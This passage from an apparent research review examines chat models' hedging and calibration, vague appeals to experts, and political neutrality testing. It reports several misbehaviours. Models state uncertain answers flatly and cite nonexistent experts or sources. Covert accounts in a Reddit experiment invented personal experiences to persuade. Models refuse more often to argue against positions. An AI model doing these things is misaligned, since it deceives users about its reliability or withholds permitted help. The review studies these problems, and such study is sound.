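GPT-5's default wording didn't separate its right answers from its wrong ones at all, and an instruction to hedge barely helped. Its numerical scores did separate them, so the model had useful information about its own reliability that its wording left out. Claude Sonnet 4's numerical scores were useless, but the instruction to hedge made its wording informative and cut its calibration error from 0.54 to 0.20.

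These calibration errors depend on what readers take each phrase to mean, and readers disagree. Tao and colleagues concede that "I believe the answer is apple" could reasonably suggest either 30% or 70% confidence.

Sadi and colleagues (2026) avoided this difficulty by having raters record only whether an answer contained a hedge. They asked models 142 factual questions in full and again with a key detail missing, so that "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models asked for clarification or declined in about a third of the incomplete cases and guessed in the rest. Their error rate rose from 39% to 52%, but they hedged their wrong guesses only slightly more often than their other mistakes (27% against 22%). Only 6% of the guesses mentioned the missing detail or stated what the model had assumed.

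Across both versions, the models hedged about 17% of their answers, while about 44% were wrong. Hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time and unhedged answers 40% of the time, giving an AUROC of only 0.56. Most of the hedges were again warranted, but there were far too few of them. However, Sadi and colleagues told the models to answer "accurately and concisely", which may have discouraged hedging, and their "unhedged" group includes answers with milder qualifiers such as "likely".

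A model's hedges could be informative even if it uses them differently from people. If a model always used "perhaps" when it was 90% confident, users could learn to interpret the word that way. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, looked for this kind of consistency in 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They estimated a model's confidence in a claim by asking the question repeatedly and counting how often the other answers contradicted the claim. They then averaged that confidence for each hedge on each of 11 sets of questions.

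The level of confidence that a given hedge signaled varied between question sets. For GPT-5, the typical error in estimating confidence from hedges was 0.11 on questions from the same set and 0.26 on questions from a different one. For most models, the ranking of expressions by confidence was fairly consistent across sets, but much of that consistency came from the difference between hedged and unhedged sentences. When Liu and Cohan excluded unhedged sentences, the average rank correlation for Qwen3-32B fell from 0.88 to 0.27. A hedge from that model may suggest some doubt, but the choice between "probably" and "possibly" is much less informative.

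Part of the difficulty lies in turning probabilities into words. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, removed the need for self-knowledge by giving nine models simulated forecasts of events such as floods and asking them to pick the best of seven phrases, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". The models, which included GPT-5.4, usually chose the same phrase when given the same forecast again. But their choices did not reliably follow the order of the probabilities, and they did worse still when describing how certain a forecast was. Giving them the summary figures directly did not solve the problem. (The scoring also penalises a model for never using some of the phrases, so a narrow vocabulary accounts for part of the failure.)

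*Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026) compared four signals of a model's confidence on multiple-choice questions in seven languages. The probabilities that the model assigned to the options were the best calibrated, followed by agreement among repeated answers, then hedging, and finally the confidence scores that the model stated. Calibration was better in English than in the other languages. Japanese speakers interpreted highly confident wording as less confident than speakers of the other six languages did.

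Terranova and colleagues also found that post-training worsened the calibration of internal probabilities but improved that of both hedges and stated scores. Their comparison covers post-training as a whole, so it can't show what preference training contributes.

Better hedging seems achievable. *MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) found that general instructions to express uncertainty brought only slight gains across 16 older models, but prompts telling a model to reflect on its own confidence improved the match between wording and confidence by up to 61%. Tao and colleagues fine-tuned the small model Qwen3-8B on 8,000 example answers whose hedges matched its measured uncertainty. On one set of everyday questions, the model's AUROC rose from 0.50 to 0.73 without any instruction to hedge. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) reports that a similar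 method preserves accuracy on the questions. The shortage of useful hedges is therefore partly a product of training, and supervised fine-tuning alone can reduce it.

The newest commercial models in these studies, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, are no longer their developers' latest, so current products may do better.

### Courtesy or concealment?

Some hedges have little to do with probability. Hedging is one part of what psychologists call conversational receptiveness, which is wording that shows a willingness to engage with an opposing view. Other parts include acknowledging the other person's perspective and stressing points of agreement. Earlier research links receptiveness to more persuasive arguments and less conflict escalation. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (Isley, Gaebler et al., 2026) argues that chat models should talk this way when they disagree with a user. For example, a model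 that judges a poem to be bad might say that it can see why the user likes the poem but thinks it has important flaws.

They tested the idea on posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Each of 200 participants read five posts and compared a reply blaming the poster with a more receptive version that gave the same verdict. Receptive versions of replies written by people scored 1.5 points higher on a seven-point quality scale. Participants also thought the poster would be more likely to listen to the receptive versions. The general pattern held even among participants who believed the poster was in the wrong.

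For replies written by chat models, the gain was only 0.13 points, perhaps because those replies were already fairly tactful. The rewriting also changed several features at once, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of hedging. Participants also only predicted whether someone else would listen.

Isley and colleagues found that telling models to be more receptive could also make them defer more to the user. They largely avoided this by having the model settle its own judgement before asking it for receptive wording. Their defence of hedging therefore applies to models that soften a verdict, not to models that decline to reach one.

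The opposing view is that hedges hide what a model could say. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's documentation for its Mythos Preview model, lists "epistemic non-cowardice" as an aim, meaning the model shouldn't give vague or heavily hedged answers to avoid controversy. OpenAI promised both fewer "unnecessary caveats" and less "overly declarative phrasing" in GPT-5.3 Instant. It reported that factual errors on questions about subjects such as medicine and law fell by 19.7% without web access and 26.8% with it. That suggests a developer can remove caveats without making answers less accurate, but OpenAI didn't report how often the remaining errors came with a hedge.

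Training a model to be agreeable may also make it hedge too little. *The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025) argues that a cooperative speaker is expected to supply an answer, so this training encourages the model to assert things it can't know. In one hypothetical example, a model with 60% confidence states flatly that Thomas Newcomen invented the first practical steam engine in 1712. The reader never sees the model's confidence, even if it is perfectly calibrated. The paper reports no measurements, but the gap between GPT-5's numerical scores and its wording is a real example of this problem.

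Tactful hedges and factual hedges often use the same words. In "I think you were unfair to your sister", "I think" softens a judgement that nobody can look up, while in "I think the dose is 20 mg", it is a sign that the reader should check. If a model adds a polite "I think" to a dose it reliably gets right, people will look the dose up needlessly and may learn to ignore the phrase when the doubt is real.

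## When do chat models appeal to experts or consensus?

A model can write "Experts recommend 20 mg" instead of "I think the dose is 20 mg". That sounds better supported, but it doesn't tell the reader who the experts are or whether they exist. InstructGPT, for example, cited nonexistent experts on eating socks. Appeals to authority take four main forms, illustrated here with invented answers to a factual question and a contested one.

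| Form | "Do antibiotics cure a cold?" | "Is it wrong to eat meat?" |
|---|---|---|
| Named, checkable source | "No. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention advises that antibiotics don't work on cold viruses." | "Peter Singer argues in *Animal Liberation* that people should stop, because animals' suffering matters as much as ours." |
| Stated consensus | "No. Doctors agree that antibiotics don't work on colds." | "Most ethicists agree that it is wrong." |
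| Unnamed authority | "Some experts believe that antibiotics don't help." | "Some ethicists believe that it is." |
| Referral to a professional | "Your doctor can tell you whether antibiotics would help." | "A philosopher or religious leader could help you think it through." |

Antibiotics don't treat colds, because they act on bacteria and colds are caused by viruses. Naming the health agency is good evidence because the agency has relevant expertise and the reader can look up its advice. The statement about doctors is harder to check, but it is also good evidence, since few patients can assess clinical trials themselves. "Some experts believe" is worse than not mentioning experts, because it makes a settled matter look open. The referral replaces an answer the model could easily have given, though it would make more sense if the user described symptoms that might not be a cold.

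On the question about meat, expert opinion counts for less. Citing Singer leads the reader to an argument they can judge for themselves, though it doesn't show that the conclusion is right. The claim about most ethicists would need a survey, and even a real majority wouldn't give the reader a reason to agree. The referral leaves the question unanswered.

"Some experts believe" is weak evidence for a claim on any subject, because it would be true whether or not the claim was true. In a field with 1,000 specialists, it is accurate whether two or 998 of them hold the view. "Most experts agree" at least requires more than 500 to hold it, provided that the model has reported their views correctly.

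### How often real answers invoke authority

*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) provides the largest count of these appeals. It searched 368,644 answers from ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity for wording that invokes research, reports, experts or some other outside authority. The answers came from conversations that users had shared publicly or agreed to release. Each answer made a checkable claim or recommendation, and the user's next message engaged with it.

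Wording that invoked an authority appeared in 31.9% of answers, but a web address appeared in only 1.33%. Counting other links and any sources stored with the conversation raised that share to just 1.46%. Answers that invoked an authority were hardly more likely than others to include a web address.

The gap is probably real, but its size is uncertain. A reviewer checked about 20 of the flagged answers and found that only two thirds invoked an authority, which would reduce 31.9% to about 21%. Nobody checked how many appeals the search missed. The transcripts can also omit sources that users saw on screen, so some answers may have had more support than they appear to. The count also combines named sources, which readers can check even without a link, with stated consensus and unnamed experts, so it doesn't measure how many appeals were vague.

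Perplexity answers questions by searching the web, and its records keep some source information, so its citations can be examined more closely. About 10% of its answers contained wording that resembled a citation, and 40% of those answers had no source in the record.

Appealing to an authority doesn't seem to stop users from questioning an answer. Biswas and Lin found that the odds of a user asking for evidence or confirmation, rather than carrying on, were 18% higher after answers that invoked an authority than after other answers. The odds of a user disputing the answer were 7% higher. Biswas and Lin adjusted for topic, model and answer length, but users may still have asked more questions because the claims were more doubtful.

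Referral to a professional is easier to recognise, and nearly every answer in Reis and colleagues' study of medical questions included one.

### Vague attribution on Wikipedia

Wikipedia editors who clean up chatbot text regard appeals to unnamed authorities as a typical sign of it. Wikipedia's guide to signs of AI writing lists phrases such as "Experts argue", "Industry reports" and "Some critics argue". One example is an article that described a river in China as "of interest to researchers and conservationists" without naming any.

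The guide also warns that chatbots exaggerate how many sources hold a view. According to an article about the singer María Zardoya, "several publications" had described the music as bridging worlds, but the article cited only two.

Wikipedia's guide is evidence that experienced readers notice the habit, but not of how common it is. heise online's *Weasel words and co* reports that the guide draws on its editors' experience of reading and editing AI-generated texts. The editors didn't compare a random sample of chatbot articles with human ones. They caution that models learned from human writing, including Wikipedia, and that people produce many of the same patterns. Asking a chatbot for a Wikipedia article may also encourage attribution, because such articles depend on sources.

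Newer chatbots may have the opposite problem. According to the guide, text from 2025 onwards more often names the outlets that have covered a subject, even when the coverage is trivial. Chatbots that can search the web may also credit a named critic with an opinion the critic never expressed. One article mentioned ABC News coverage as a sign that a pancake restaurant in Adelaide was well known, but the reference for that sentence did not exist.

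A proper count would need to separate these cases. *FactAppeal* (2025) does this for news articles by labelling which factual claims appeal to a source, whether the article names the source, and what kind of source it is, such as an expert or a witness. Researchers could apply the same labels to chatbot answers and to human answers to the same questions.

### Authority claims by covert accounts

The most detailed coding of authority claims uses chatbot comments from a secret experiment on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions. Researchers at the University of Zurich ran AI accounts there between November 2024 and March 2025. After the forum's moderators disclosed the experiment, Reddit allowed them to release the comments. In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) analysed all 1,532 comments using six categories adapted from earlier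 research on Wikipedia discussions, and a comment could fall into more than one.

| Kind of authority claim | What the comment appeals to | Comments | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| External | Outside sources such as laws or research reports | 1,146 | 74.8% |
| Experiential | The writer's own experience | 991 | 64.7% |
| Social expectations | What wider groups supposedly believe or expect | 238 | 15.5% |
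| Institutional | A position in an organisation, or a governing authority | 99 | 6.5% |
| Credentials | Education, training or professional expertise | 59 | 3.9% |
| Forum | The platform's own rules or norms | 2 | 0.1% |

These figures do not show how chat models behave by default, because the Zurich researchers set the models up to persuade. They used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 405B and a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on comments that had changed people's minds. They told the models not to prioritise ethical considerations. For each post, the system generated 16 replies, and an AI judge ranked them in a tournament to choose the one to publish. If the judge favoured authority claims, this step alone would have made them more common in the published replies.

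A language model has no career or childhood to draw on, so any first-person story in these comments was invented. Such stories are the opposite of the "As an AI" disclaimer. The high rate of experiential claims probably reflects the unusual setting, especially the instructions and the selection of replies, more than any ordinary habit.

The categories also don't match the four forms. "External" covers both a named law and an unidentified study, so the 74.8% may include many appeals that nobody could check. "Social expectations" covers claims about what most people think, which is not the same as agreement among experts. A Llama model did the labelling, and the most thorough human checks covered a different part of the study, on cognitive biases.

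Jaidka and Ahmed conclude that the accounts appealed to authority far more than people on the same forum do. They had no human comments from the same threads, so they relied on earlier studies. One of these, *Incivility and Rigidity* (Churina and Jaidka, 2024), has a Reddit baseline with 67 texts that make no authority claim, 19 that appeal to personal experience and two that cite an outside source. The sample is small, and the paper's tables give some of the same counts under different labels. The direction is probably right because the contrast with 74.8% is so large, but the size of the difference is unknown.

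Citing more evidence may not be the best way to persuade. *Auditing Counterfire* (Verma, Jaidka and Churina, 2024) tested replies that older models, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo, wrote to posts from the same forum. People preferred rebuttals in a "reciprocal" style, which engages with the other person, to rebuttals that focused on evidence.

### Why a model might attribute opinions to others

One plausible cause is a standard that penalises a model for voicing opinions as its own. OpenAI, for example, measures "personal political expression", in which a model presents political opinions as its own, as a form of bias. Under such a standard, a model would be penalised for saying "Closing the high street to cars is a good idea", but might not be for saying "Many planners think that closing the high street is a good idea", although this also encourages the reader to favour the closure. A model trained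 to meet the standard would therefore have a reason to attribute opinions to others.

This is an inference from how such a standard would work, not an experimental finding. The standard applies to opinions, so it doesn't explain why a model would write "some experts believe" about a plain fact. It also doesn't explain why the experts are unnamed, since "the planner Jane Smith thinks" would meet the standard just as well. A simpler explanation for the vagueness may be that a model answering from memory might not know who holds the view, and that a reader can't easily disprove a claim about "many planners".

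The habit could also come from the training text, because journalists and encyclopedia editors routinely attribute opinions to other people. There is some evidence that training text affects a related behaviour, deciding which sentences need a citation. *Aligning Large Language Model Behavior with Human Citation Preferences* (2026) compares models' decisions with people's on 6,000 human-labelled sentences. They differed partly because of what the models had learned from their training data.

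To test the inference, a developer could train two copies of a model under standards that differ only in whether they penalise personal opinions. If the inference is right, the copy trained with the penalty should attribute views to others more often than the other copy on contested questions, but about as often on factual ones.

### Does preference training encourage authority appeals?

There is no direct evidence on whether preference training causes appeals to authority, because none of the studies above compares a base model with its chat version or counts these appeals before and after preference training. The closest evidence is on whether raters prefer answers with citations, and the results vary with who the raters are.

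Ordinary users seem to like citations, even irrelevant ones. In *Search Arena* (2025), users compared answers from chat models that can search the web and tended to choose the answer with more citations. Irrelevant citations helped an answer almost as much as citations that supported its claims (regression coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29), while citations that contradicted the claims had no significant effect. A reward model trained on these choices could learn to give higher scores to answers whose citations only appear to support their claims.

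Researchers are less easily impressed by citations. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) analysed 12,249 comparisons of answers to scientific questions, judged by 102 researchers who could consult the cited sources. They estimated the effect of citations separately from the effects of length and content. When an answer's lead over its rival in number of citations grew by one standard deviation, its chance of winning fell by 3.5 percentage points. The same increase in its lead in citation diversity, meaning how evenly the citations were spread over different sources, raised its chance by 1.8 points.

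Hou and colleagues also gave the comparisons to four AI judges, which couldn't open the sources. All four favoured diverse citations more strongly than the researchers did, by 5.2 to 7.5 points. Skywork-Critic, the only one trained as a reward model, penalised a higher number of citations by 12.8 points, while two of the others showed no significant preference about the number. Replacing human raters with an AI judge could therefore change how a model cites its sources, in a direction that depends on the judge.

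These preferences are for formal citations, while "experts believe" gives the reader no source to open. Raters who reward links might mark down unnamed experts, or might find them just as reassuring. Researchers could test this directly by asking each intermediate version of Olmo 3 the same factual and contested questions and counting the four forms separately, much as Šekrst did for "As an AI" with OLMo 2.

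## How do chat models answer political questions?

When someone asks a chat model for a political opinion, it usually describes other people's. Suppose an American user asks, "Should we end state-sponsored murder?", meaning the death penalty. An invented but typical answer might read:

"Capital punishment is a deeply contested issue. Opponents point to wrongful convictions and the finality of the sentence. Supporters argue that the worst crimes deserve it and that it brings justice to victims' families. Your view may depend on how you weigh retribution against the risk of an irreversible mistake. I'd rather not take a side, but I'm happy to explain either case in more detail."

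This answer has four common features. It replaces the user's loaded term with a neutral one, lists arguments on both sides, makes the conclusion depend on the user's values, and gives no verdict.

The neutral term is easy to defend, because repeating the user's wording would concede that executions are murder. The list reframes the question, but it helps anyone who has heard only one side. The appeal to values fits the question of how much retribution matters, but how often courts sentence innocent people to death and whether executions deter killers are questions of fact, and the answer gives no evidence on either.

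*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) describes a study in which Andrew Hall, Sean Westwood and Justin Grimmer put 30 political questions to 24 models, and more than 10,000 Americans rated the slant of the answers. A model from Alibaba answered that the death penalty should be abolished because it allows no second chance, and didn't mention victims' families or deterrence. Raters saw this as left-leaning. A neutral answer from a Google model gave strong arguments for both sides. It gave no verdict and concluded instead that there is "no widespread consensus on this issue", which is true of American opinion.

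Both Democratic and Republican raters perceived nearly all of the models' answers to 18 of the 30 questions as left-leaning. When the researchers told models to be neutral, raters found the answers less biased and of higher quality, and were more likely to trust them. Developers therefore have a commercial reason to encourage disclaimers, hedging, appeals to authority and topic avoidance.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic test their models

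AI companies also have a political reason to make their models neutral. In July 2025, the White House required government contractors to supply "ideologically neutral" AI. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) write in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* that AI companies responded by using neutrality tests to tune their models, although Anthropic had been reporting on political bias since February 2025.

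OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), published that October, describes a test of about 500 prompts on 100 topics. Each topic has five versions, from charged liberal to charged conservative. On immigration, the neutral version asks what role the border plays in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy. The charged liberal version complains of "racist border militarization", and the charged conservative one begins, "Our country is being invaded". A GPT-5 model grades the answers for five kinds of bias:

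- User invalidation: dismissing the user's viewpoint, for example by putting the user's words in scare quotes.
- User escalation: echoing and amplifying the slant of the prompt.
- Personal political expression: presenting political opinions as the model's own.
- Asymmetric coverage: emphasising one side when several legitimate views exist and the user hasn't asked for just one.
- Political refusal: declining to engage without a valid reason.

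Bias scores run from 0 to 1, and lower is better. The older models o3 and GPT-4o scored 0.138 and 0.107, and OpenAI reports that the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. The absolute numbers are hard to interpret because even the reference answers OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity scored above zero. Models stayed close to objective on neutral and mildly slanted prompts but showed moderate bias on charged ones. Charged liberal prompts had the largest effect.

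In OpenAI's test of its own models, refusals were rare. The most common faults were giving personal opinions, covering one side more than the other, and escalating the user's political stance. By this measure, the models err mainly by saying too much about politics, whereas the usual complaint is that they say too little. But the test was unlikely to detect much reticence, because a model that answered every question about what the country should do with a fair survey of opinion would avoid all five faults it measured, even if users wanted a verdict.

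OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. Most conversations aren't political, so the rate among political responses could be much higher. If one response in a thousand dealt with a contested political question, nearly a tenth of those could be biased and the estimate would still be correct.

A month later, Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) took a different approach, asking for the same kind of help from opposing sides. One pair of prompts concerns Democratic and Republican healthcare policies. The full set has 1,350 pairs on 150 topics, and the tasks include persuasive essays, analysis of evidence, stories and jokes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether each pair of answers showed similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence, whether the answers acknowledged opposing views, and whether the model refused. (Anthropic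 gives exact figures in its text only for the models that ranked highest on opposing views, so the table gives an upper limit for the others. It does the same for two refusal rates.)

| Model | Even-handed | Acknowledges opposing views | Refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | under 31% | under 9% |
| Grok 4 | 96% | 34% | near zero |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 46% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 35% | 3% |
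| GPT-5 | 89% | under 31% | under 9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 31% | 9% |

Anthropic originally gave 28% for Sonnet 4.5's acknowledgement of opposing views and corrected it to 35% eleven days later.

The comparison between companies is only approximate. Claude had a system prompt with instructions to be politically even-handed, while GPT-5 and Gemini had no system prompt. Claude also graded the answers, including its own, though it ranked two competitors above the Claude models. Anthropic had GPT-5 grade some of the answers too. The two graders agreed on even-handedness 92% of the time, compared with 85% for human graders in a similar exercise. This agreement suggests that the grades are consistent, but both models could be missing the same faults.

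The graders disagreed most about Llama 4. Anthropic attributed this partly to GPT-5 sometimes passing evasive answers that Claude did not. Llama 4's low score may therefore reflect vague answers as well as partisan ones.

There is little sign that Claude has changed much since then. In Claude Sonnet 5's 2026 system card (the technical report that accompanies a release), Anthropic describes the model's performance on "bias and integrity" as similar to that of its predecessors, though that category is broader than politics. *Clash of Languages* used an adapted version of Anthropic's test on 11 models in use in early 2026. Across 16 languages, it graded 85.5% of 12,318 pairs as even-handed. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 81.2%, GPT-5.4 mini 83.7% and Grok 4 Fast 89.9%.

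Gemini 3 Flash scored highest, at 99.6%, and was also the grader. Two other graders were no harsher on its answers, but they were more lenient overall. On a common set of pairs, the share that passed ranged from 85.9% with Gemini as grader to 97.2% with GPT-5.4 mini. All three graders found the most unevenness on the same topics. With Gemini as grader, 60–75% of pairs on gender, immigration and climate change passed, compared with more than 82% on every other topic.

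### When "however" counts as balance

Anthropic measures opposing views by looking for qualifications, caveats and uncertainty, including words such as "however" and "although". *Clash of Languages* adapted Anthropic's definition and looks for much the same things, but calls them hedging. The sentence "However, critics say the policy costs too much" would therefore count towards balance in Anthropic's study and as hedging in *Clash of Languages*.

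The better label depends on the request. If a user asks what a higher minimum wage would do, the critics' objection is useful information, but it may just weaken a persuasive essay that the user requested in favour of the increase. OpenAI's test doesn't count one-sided coverage as a fault when the user has asked for one side. Anthropic's figures combine both kinds of request, so Opus 4.1's 46% could mean that it analyses issues more fully or weakens more of the persuasive essays people ask for.

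Anthropic's results also suggest that adding counterarguments doesn't make a model even-handed. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest for even-handedness but acknowledged opposing views in fewer than 31% of its answers. Llama 4 acknowledged them slightly more often and had by far the lowest score.

Where a model puts its caveats matters more than how often it uses them. A model that adds "however" to essays against immigration but not to essays in favour is biased, even if its overall rate of caveats looks moderate. *Clash of Languages* found this kind of imbalance. On a five-point scale, answers arguing against a position scored 0.43 points higher for hedging than answers arguing for it, and the difference appeared in every language.

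### Neutrality as approval from both sides

Stray and colleagues object that the companies don't rigorously define terms such as "bias" and "balance" in their tests, rely on a single liberal-conservative scale, and never ask the public. They also call the tests proprietary and opaque, which is unfair to Anthropic, since it published its prompts and grading instructions. They propose defining a neutral answer by how people on each side of an issue receive it.

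Let s₁(y) and s₂(y) be the average approval that an answer y gets from the two sides. The first step is to discard any answer that another answer beats, meaning that one side likes the other answer more and the remaining side likes it at least as much. The answers left over form a set P, known as the Pareto frontier. The neutral answer is the one in P with the smallest gap in approval:

y* = the y in P that minimises |s₁(y) − s₂(y)|

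The first step prevents a bad answer from counting as neutral just because both sides dislike it equally. A refusal, for example, might show no slant and still fail.

To test the definition, Stray and colleagues took 200 prompts from Reddit posts, some neutral and some angry, about 20 issues, including abortion, gun control and immigration. Five models answered in their usual way. GPT-5.4 also wrote a one-sided answer for each side and a balanced answer, which had a short paragraph for each side and a closing sentence about trade-offs. Each of 7,434 Americans gave their position on four issues and rated one answer on each, without knowing which model wrote it. In the table, 0.5 is the midpoint of the scale, 0.75 means "agree" with the statement "I approve of this AI response", and the last column shows how often each answer was the neutral one.

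| Answer | Approval, conservative side | Approval, liberal side | Neutral answer, share of issues |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 10% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, default | 0.62 | 0.69 | 15% |
| GPT-5.4, default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 15% |
| Llama Maverick, default | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0% |
| Grok 4.1, default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4, conservative | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0% |
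| GPT-5.4, liberal | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0% |

Liberals and conservatives approved of Grok's answers almost equally, but both liked the balanced answers more, so Grok's were never the neutral choice. Liberals liked the other four models' default answers more than conservatives did. Conservatives' distrust of AI in general can't explain this difference, because they liked the balanced answers about as much as liberals did. Asking GPT-5.4 for a balanced answer instead of its default raised approval by eight points among conservatives and lowered it by only three among liberals.

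People preferred answers that took their own side, but by only six points on average. The preference was much stronger on some issues. Conservatives' approval of the balanced answer on abortion was 26% lower than their approval of the one-sided answer, and liberals' approval was 14% lower on cutting police funding. Stray and colleagues attribute these gaps to people disapproving of any mention of the other side.

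The study is good evidence that people who disagree about policy can approve of the same answer. It is weaker evidence that users are satisfied when a model doesn't take a side, because participants rated answers to other people's questions, and one participant praised Grok for immediately stating its answer on gun control. Approval also doesn't measure accuracy, and Stray and colleagues chose questions of value, such as whether to tax carbon, over questions of fact, such as whether the climate is changing.

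### The same topic in another language

What a model writes as a neutral answer can change with the language of the prompt. *Clash of Languages* measured this by having 11 models write supporting, opposing and neutral passages on 14 topics in 16 languages. One prompt asked for a news article about climate change that focused on mitigation and supported environmental policies.

For each model, topic and language, the researchers trained a simple classifier to tell the model's own favourable passages from its unfavourable ones, then used it to see where the neutral passages fell between the two. On immigration, for example, neutral passages leaned further towards the favourable side in French than in English. The gap was widest on democracy, where neutral passages were much closer to the favourable side in Arabic than in Japanese.

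No language was consistently more favourable than the others. Chinese and Portuguese were far apart on public transport, but on most other topics the gap shrank or reversed. Language explained 62% of the systematic variation in neutral passages, and the choice of model explained 12%. The same shifts appeared in models from different companies, so switching to another company's model wouldn't remove them.

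However, this systematic variation made up only 12% of the total. The rest came from differences between passages on the same topic, in the same language and by the same model, mostly because the prompts were worded differently. Even replacing one word with a near-synonym, such as "about" with "regarding", moved the result by 0.16 units, compared with 0.28 for a change of language and 0.09 for a change of model. Each prompt also had only one translation, made by Claude Opus 4.7, so some of the language effect could come from that model's word choices.

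The models refused to argue against a position almost three times as often as they refused to argue for one. In about 74,000 requests across all the languages, they refused 554 times to argue against a position, 194 times to argue for one and 42 times to write neutrally. Three models, GPT-5.4 mini, Solar Pro 3 and Qwen-Plus, accounted for 84% of the refusals, while Gemini 3 Flash and Mistral Large never refused.

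The imbalance does not clearly favour the left or the right. Arguing against a position could mean opposing gender or environmental policies, but also national identity, religious belief or defence operations. In some cases, such as an editorial against democratic governance, the models may have been avoiding text that seemed hostile or extreme. A user who wants to understand the case against a position is still slightly more likely to be refused than one who wants the case for it.

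### When the user has to decide

Many of these tests ask a model to write about an issue. *Advising or Convincing?* (2026) compares this with giving advice, using 220 contested questions that range from cancelling student debt to choosing between two kinds of software. The researchers first forced each of six models to pick an answer, to find its own position. All six then argued either side almost equally well. But when a user asked for advice on a decision, all six shifted towards their own position, by very different amounts. On public policy, some models went along with the user, some followed their own position and some abstained.

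A model that passes a test of even-handed writing may still give one-sided advice. It could write equally good essays for and against student debt relief, but still push a user toward one side when they ask for help deciding whether to support it.

Advice can also lean towards whatever policy is already in place. Seth Wynes, Aarya Shah and Victoria Milardović found this in *Large language models exhibit status quo bias in climate-relevant advice*, which the University of Waterloo's *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change* (2026) summarises. The models recommended going ahead with a plan 70% of the time when it was already in place, but only 34% of the time when the same plan was new.

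ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) tests whether chatbots give different advice about a policy when it is already in place. In one dilemma, a political staffer asks whether wind turbines should have to pause while birds migrate, which would reduce the emissions they save by 1%. The chatbot advised against it. When the pause was already policy and the staffer asked about repealing it, the same chatbot advised keeping it. The researchers wrote 24 such scenarios, varied the trade-off from 1% to 100%, presented each as both a new and an existing policy, and collected 28,800 answers from six models. Differences between models explained only 6.2% of the variation.

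Favouring an existing policy can be reasonable, since repeal is disruptive and the policy may have survived earlier scrutiny. The models might have assumed that these reasons applied, although the paired dilemmas differed only in which option was already in place. Alternatively, the models may have a more general preference for doing nothing. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* describes a study of moral dilemmas in which models preferred inaction more strongly than people did, and their answers depended on whether a question was framed as "yes" or "no". The chatbot in the wind-turbine example in effect said no twice, which could reflect either a habit of saying no or a preference for existing policy.

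The effect may also be specific to policy. Wynes and colleagues saw no strong sign of it in advice about recipes or home heating.

### Reticence and false balance

One reason for chat models to withhold their political opinions is that they can change people's views. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports that chatbots arguing about policies such as the minimum wage shifted people's views, including those of people who initially disagreed. All the models were more persuasive when they argued for the Democratic position. Those chatbots were trying to persuade, but Stray and colleagues cite earlier research in which conversations with a model changed political attitudes even when nobody intended them to. If a popular model volunteered its opinions, any slant would push many people in the same direction.

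Anthropic also argues that a model should respect users' independence and help them form their own judgements, and that it fails to do so if it favours one side, openly or subtly. Some of the traits in Anthropic's character training serve this aim. The company wants Claude to be able to describe each side's views in terms that side would recognise and support, which takes more work than declining to comment.

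Stray and colleagues see neutrality as a way to preserve a source of information that both sides trust. They draw on John Stuart Mill's view that people should meet opposing arguments in their most persuasive form, and on John Rawls's idea that fair rules are those people would choose without knowing their own place in society. They think there should be some widely used models that most people trust, but not that every AI should be neutral.

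Balanced answers seem to earn trust. *News chatbots that present multiple viewpoints tend to earn the trust* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in which even people with strong conspiracy beliefs responded well to news chatbots that gave balanced viewpoints. That could help accurate information reach them, but it could also mean that they liked seeing their beliefs treated as one reasonable view among several.

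This second possibility is the traditional complaint about false balance, that giving both sides equal space makes a settled matter look open. Some participants in Stray and colleagues' study made a broader complaint. After reading a balanced answer about school vouchers, one wrote, "There are not two sides of this coin". But millions of people disagree about whether public money should pay for private schooling, and the question is partly one of values, so objecting to any mention of the opposing arguments is closer to taking a side than to finding an error.

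Both companies try to limit balance to open questions. OpenAI expects several perspectives where "multiple, legitimate viewpoints exist", and Anthropic expects them where there is no empirical or moral consensus. Deciding which questions qualify can itself be political. Public approval can't settle which ones do, because, as Hall points out in Harrison, users may regard an inaccurate answer as neutral or an accurate one as slanted. Stray and colleagues suggest that the need to satisfy both sides would encourage factual accuracy, but they haven't tested this.

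Hall also warns that neutral answers could reinforce the status quo. If a model answers "Should we abolish the death penalty?" with equal lists of arguments for and against, opponents of the death penalty get no help in changing a law that already suits its supporters. One remedy would be to offer models with different political outlooks, so that no company dictates values to everyone, but Hall worries that people would then hear only what they already believe.

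A model can avoid much false balance without taking a political side by separating the factual parts of a question from the value judgments. On the death penalty, for example, it could report how often courts have exonerated people on death row and how strong the evidence on deterrence is, including where researchers disagree. It could then leave the user to decide how much retribution matters.

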